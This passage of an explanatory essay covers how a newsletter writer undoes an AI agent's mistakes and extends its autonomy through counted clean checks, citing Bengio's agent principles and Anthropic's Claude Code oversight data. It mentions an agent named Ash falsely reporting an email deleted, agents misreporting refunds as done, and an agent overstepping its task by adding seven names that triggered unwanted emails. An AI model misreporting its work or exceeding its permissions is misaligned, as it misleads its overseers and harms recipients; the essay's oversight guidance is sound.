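| Clears the cloud browser's cookies | Website logins in that browser | App connections and memories |
| Resets the Dot | Its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks | Anything ChatGPT saved separately |
| Deletes the Dot | The context it retained | ChatGPT's own chats, files and memories |

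Cookies have their own row because a Dot can reach the same service through a connected app or through the app's website. A user might disconnect the app and forget that the Dot is still signed in to the website.

A user can also restore a connection by accident. Dots share their plugin permissions with ordinary ChatGPT and Codex, so reconnecting a mailbox to ask ChatGPT a question may give the Dot access to it again. Other accounts with the same information may still be connected. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* recommends disconnecting every app that can still supply the information, and notes that some providers have their own unlinking controls.

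Deleting the Dot and creating a new one may not remove false information, because the new Dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, which the deletion leaves in place. If a false sponsorship price is also stored there, the new Dot can pick it up on its first day. The user therefore has to remove the price from ChatGPT too. Deleting the chat isn't enough, because a memory made from it can remain. OpenAI advises deleting the saved memory, the original chat, and any file or summary that repeats the information. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

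The writer can simply search her agent's memory files for the seven addresses and the host's sentence, and delete both.

### Four kinds of undo

Not everything the agent did that week can be repaired in the same way.

| Repair | Newsletter example | What she doesn't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Restore from a copy | An overwritten research note | Changes made since the copy |
| Reverse with a second action | A paused advertisement | The days it didn't run |
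| Correct in public | A post with a false figure | Readers who saw only the first version |
| None | An email that a stranger has read | Everything except the chance to apologise |

Restoring a backup is the most complete repair if the backup is recent and the agent can't alter it. With nightly backups, she loses at most a day of notes. But restoring a whole file also removes any good changes made since the backup. Restoring Wednesday's list of people who had replied would remove the seven wrong names, but also every genuine reply added since then, so she deletes the seven entries by hand.

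Database engineers use the term "compensating transaction" for a second action that offsets the first. It doesn't restore the original situation. Tom's Guide gives the example of a subscription at an old rate that the company no longer offers to new customers. If an agent cancels it, the user can sign up again, but probably at a higher price.

The writer also has to check that a repair worked. Tom's Guide notes that finding a refund policy, submitting a request and receiving the money are different outcomes. An agent may report any of them as "refund done", so she checks the card statement. Ash falsely reported that an email had been deleted, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent to confirm its own repairs.

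She can't recall the seven emails. Each one promised more details the following week, so the recipients may wait for a follow-up if she does nothing. She writes to each of them once to say that the email was a mistake and they needn't reply, then adds them to the do-not-contact list. She writes these messages herself because an automated apology, though quicker, would come from the system that has just failed.

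Delaying an action can move it to a row of the table where it is easier to undo. While an approved email waits in the outreach queue, she can delete it before anyone outside sees it. If she finds an error early on Thursday, twenty of that week's emails have gone out, but she can still correct the other thirty.

### Autonomy as something earned

Stopping and repairing deal with past mistakes. She also has to decide how much the agent may do next week.

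Bengio and colleagues address this in a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principle on human oversight starts from the problem that people can't approve every action when an agent takes a long series of them. If an agent proves reliable, its users can relax the approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers should use performance data to decide when to relax the requirements, instead of setting them once. Whoever deploys the agent should match oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity.

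The principle seems right, but it doesn't specify how much performance data is enough. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters, and the agent may have changed since the record was made. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they call agents that improve themselves through experience a "moving target". An agent with a growing memory also changes over time, though to a milder degree.

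### What experienced users of coding agents do

Anthropic's February 2026 data on its coding agent, Claude Code, is the best available on how people extend autonomy in practice. Experienced users skipped approvals in about twice the share of sessions that new users did, and they also interrupted the agent more often. Experienced users had roughly 750 sessions and new users had fewer than 50, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

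Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Suppose that in 100 steps a beginner refuses six actions at permission prompts and interrupts five times, while an experienced user gets no prompts and interrupts nine times. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but corrects the agent 9 times rather than 11. Even experienced users left more than 90 percent of steps alone. Among customers who build directly on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of tool calls in simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67 percent in complex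 ones.

People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who don't. Users whose files the agent ruined in the first week may have stopped using it, which would leave a more trusting group.

Experienced users probably do supervise agents differently from new users, but it is unclear whether they supervise them better. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare the share of harmful actions that each group catches, which interruption rates don't measure. The earlier test with paid coders suggests that experienced users may not lose much protection by giving up prompts, because the coders blocked few dangerous commands even when prompted.

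For the newsletter it matters less than it might seem, because sending an email takes about a second and there is nothing to interrupt.

### How many clean actions are enough

The writer can get a number from her earlier rule for when review pays. Review stops being worthwhile once the chance of a bad action, $p$, is below $r/(dL)$, where $r$ is the cost of a review, $d$ the share of bad actions it catches, and $L$ the loss from one that gets through. After $n$ clean checks, she can be 95 percent confident that $p$ is below about $3/(nd)$. (This is the limit she used for research claims, adjusted for errors she misses.) Setting the second quantity below the first gives

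$$\frac{3}{nd} < \frac{r}{dL} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \frac{3L}{r}.$$

The number of clean checks she needs is therefore three times the cost of one mistake divided by the cost of one review. The share $d$ cancels out because careless checking makes a clean record less informative and future reviews less valuable by the same proportion.

With her time at 40 dollars an hour and some invented losses, the rule gives these numbers:

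| Action | Loss if bad | Cost of one check | Clean checks needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move up to 1 dollar a day between ads | $7 | $1.33 | 16 | 16 weeks |
| Move up to 2 dollars a day between ads | $14 | $1.33 | 32 | 32 weeks |
| Publish a social post | $20 | $0.33 | 180 | 36 weeks |
| Send the weekly issue | $2,000 | $10 | 600 | 11.5 years |
| Send a batch of 50 outreach emails | $500 | $0.50 | 3,000 | 58 years |

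She counts outreach in batches because emails with the same text aren't independent tests. If she had counted each email separately, at a loss of 10 dollars each, 60 clean emails would have been enough, which is just over a week's work.

Granting a smaller permission is a quicker way to extend the agent's authority than waiting, as the first two rows show. Halving the amount the agent may move halves the loss from a bad decision, so the agent can qualify for the smaller permission in half the time.

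An action counts as clean only if she checked it against a source or a service record and would have approved it unchanged. Actions she didn't check don't count. For the advertising, "clean" means the agent used the right figures and kept to the limits, since she can't tell from a week's clicks whether moving the money was wise.

When an action reaches its number, she raises it by one delegation level. Posts would go from "act after approval" to "act and report", and she would still check one in five. She doesn't raise any action that could ruin her, however long its record. She also doesn't raise actions that take up strangers' time, because $L$ leaves out the harm a bad email does to its recipient.

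Because $d$ cancels, the rule can mislead her. If she catches almost nothing, she will eventually stop reviewing under the rule. That is right in a narrow sense, because the reviews are useless, but the agent may still be making mistakes. So she has a program occasionally insert a draft with a known error into the queue. If she misses several of these errors, she improves the check before she trusts the record.

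### What lowers the level

Ordinary errors, such as a wrong date in a draft post, don't lower the agent's level, but they raise the number of checks needed. After one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the posts need about 285 checks in total instead of 180. She doesn't reset the count to zero and wait for a clean run, because a bad agent would eventually produce one by luck.

After a single confirmed case of overreach, she immediately lowers that kind of action by one level, even if the result was useful. She also fixes whatever allowed the overreach and starts a new count. Her estimate of $L$ assumes that the agent stays within its task. If the agent pays for a newsletter to find an address, that estimate is wrong, no matter how many accurate addresses the agent has found.

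Under this rule, because the agent added the seven names, it loses permission to edit the list of people who have replied. It can now suggest names, but she must confirm each one. It can still save research notes without her approval because those can't trigger an email.

She also restarts the count when the model or a tool changes. The record applies only to a particular combination of model, tools and instructions, and a version that is better on average can still fail on tasks the old one handled. The agent had been adding names to the list for weeks without harm. The seven emails went out because the outreach program began to treat the list as permission to send that Tuesday, even though the agent's model and tools were unchanged. So she also restarts the count for an action whenever she changes what happens as a result of it.

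Restarting wastes information, since a new version usually has much in common with the old one. For posts, the agent might also never earn more authority, because few models will go 36 weeks without an update. She can recover much of the time by running 180 saved assignments on the new version with publishing turned off. Reading the results at half a minute each takes an hour and a half. The saved assignments can't cover situations that haven't come up yet, so she then approves the first 20 real posts as before.

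On 31 March all the permissions expire, and she goes through her tally. The agent has made twelve advertising proposals, all clean, but it needs sixteen before it can move a dollar a day by itself. She renews that permission unchanged and makes a note to review it at the end of April. The posts have 63 clean checks and two errors, so they stay at "act after approval". She doesn't renew the acknowledgement rule, because only four people were due a thank-you in March and she can write that many short emails herself.
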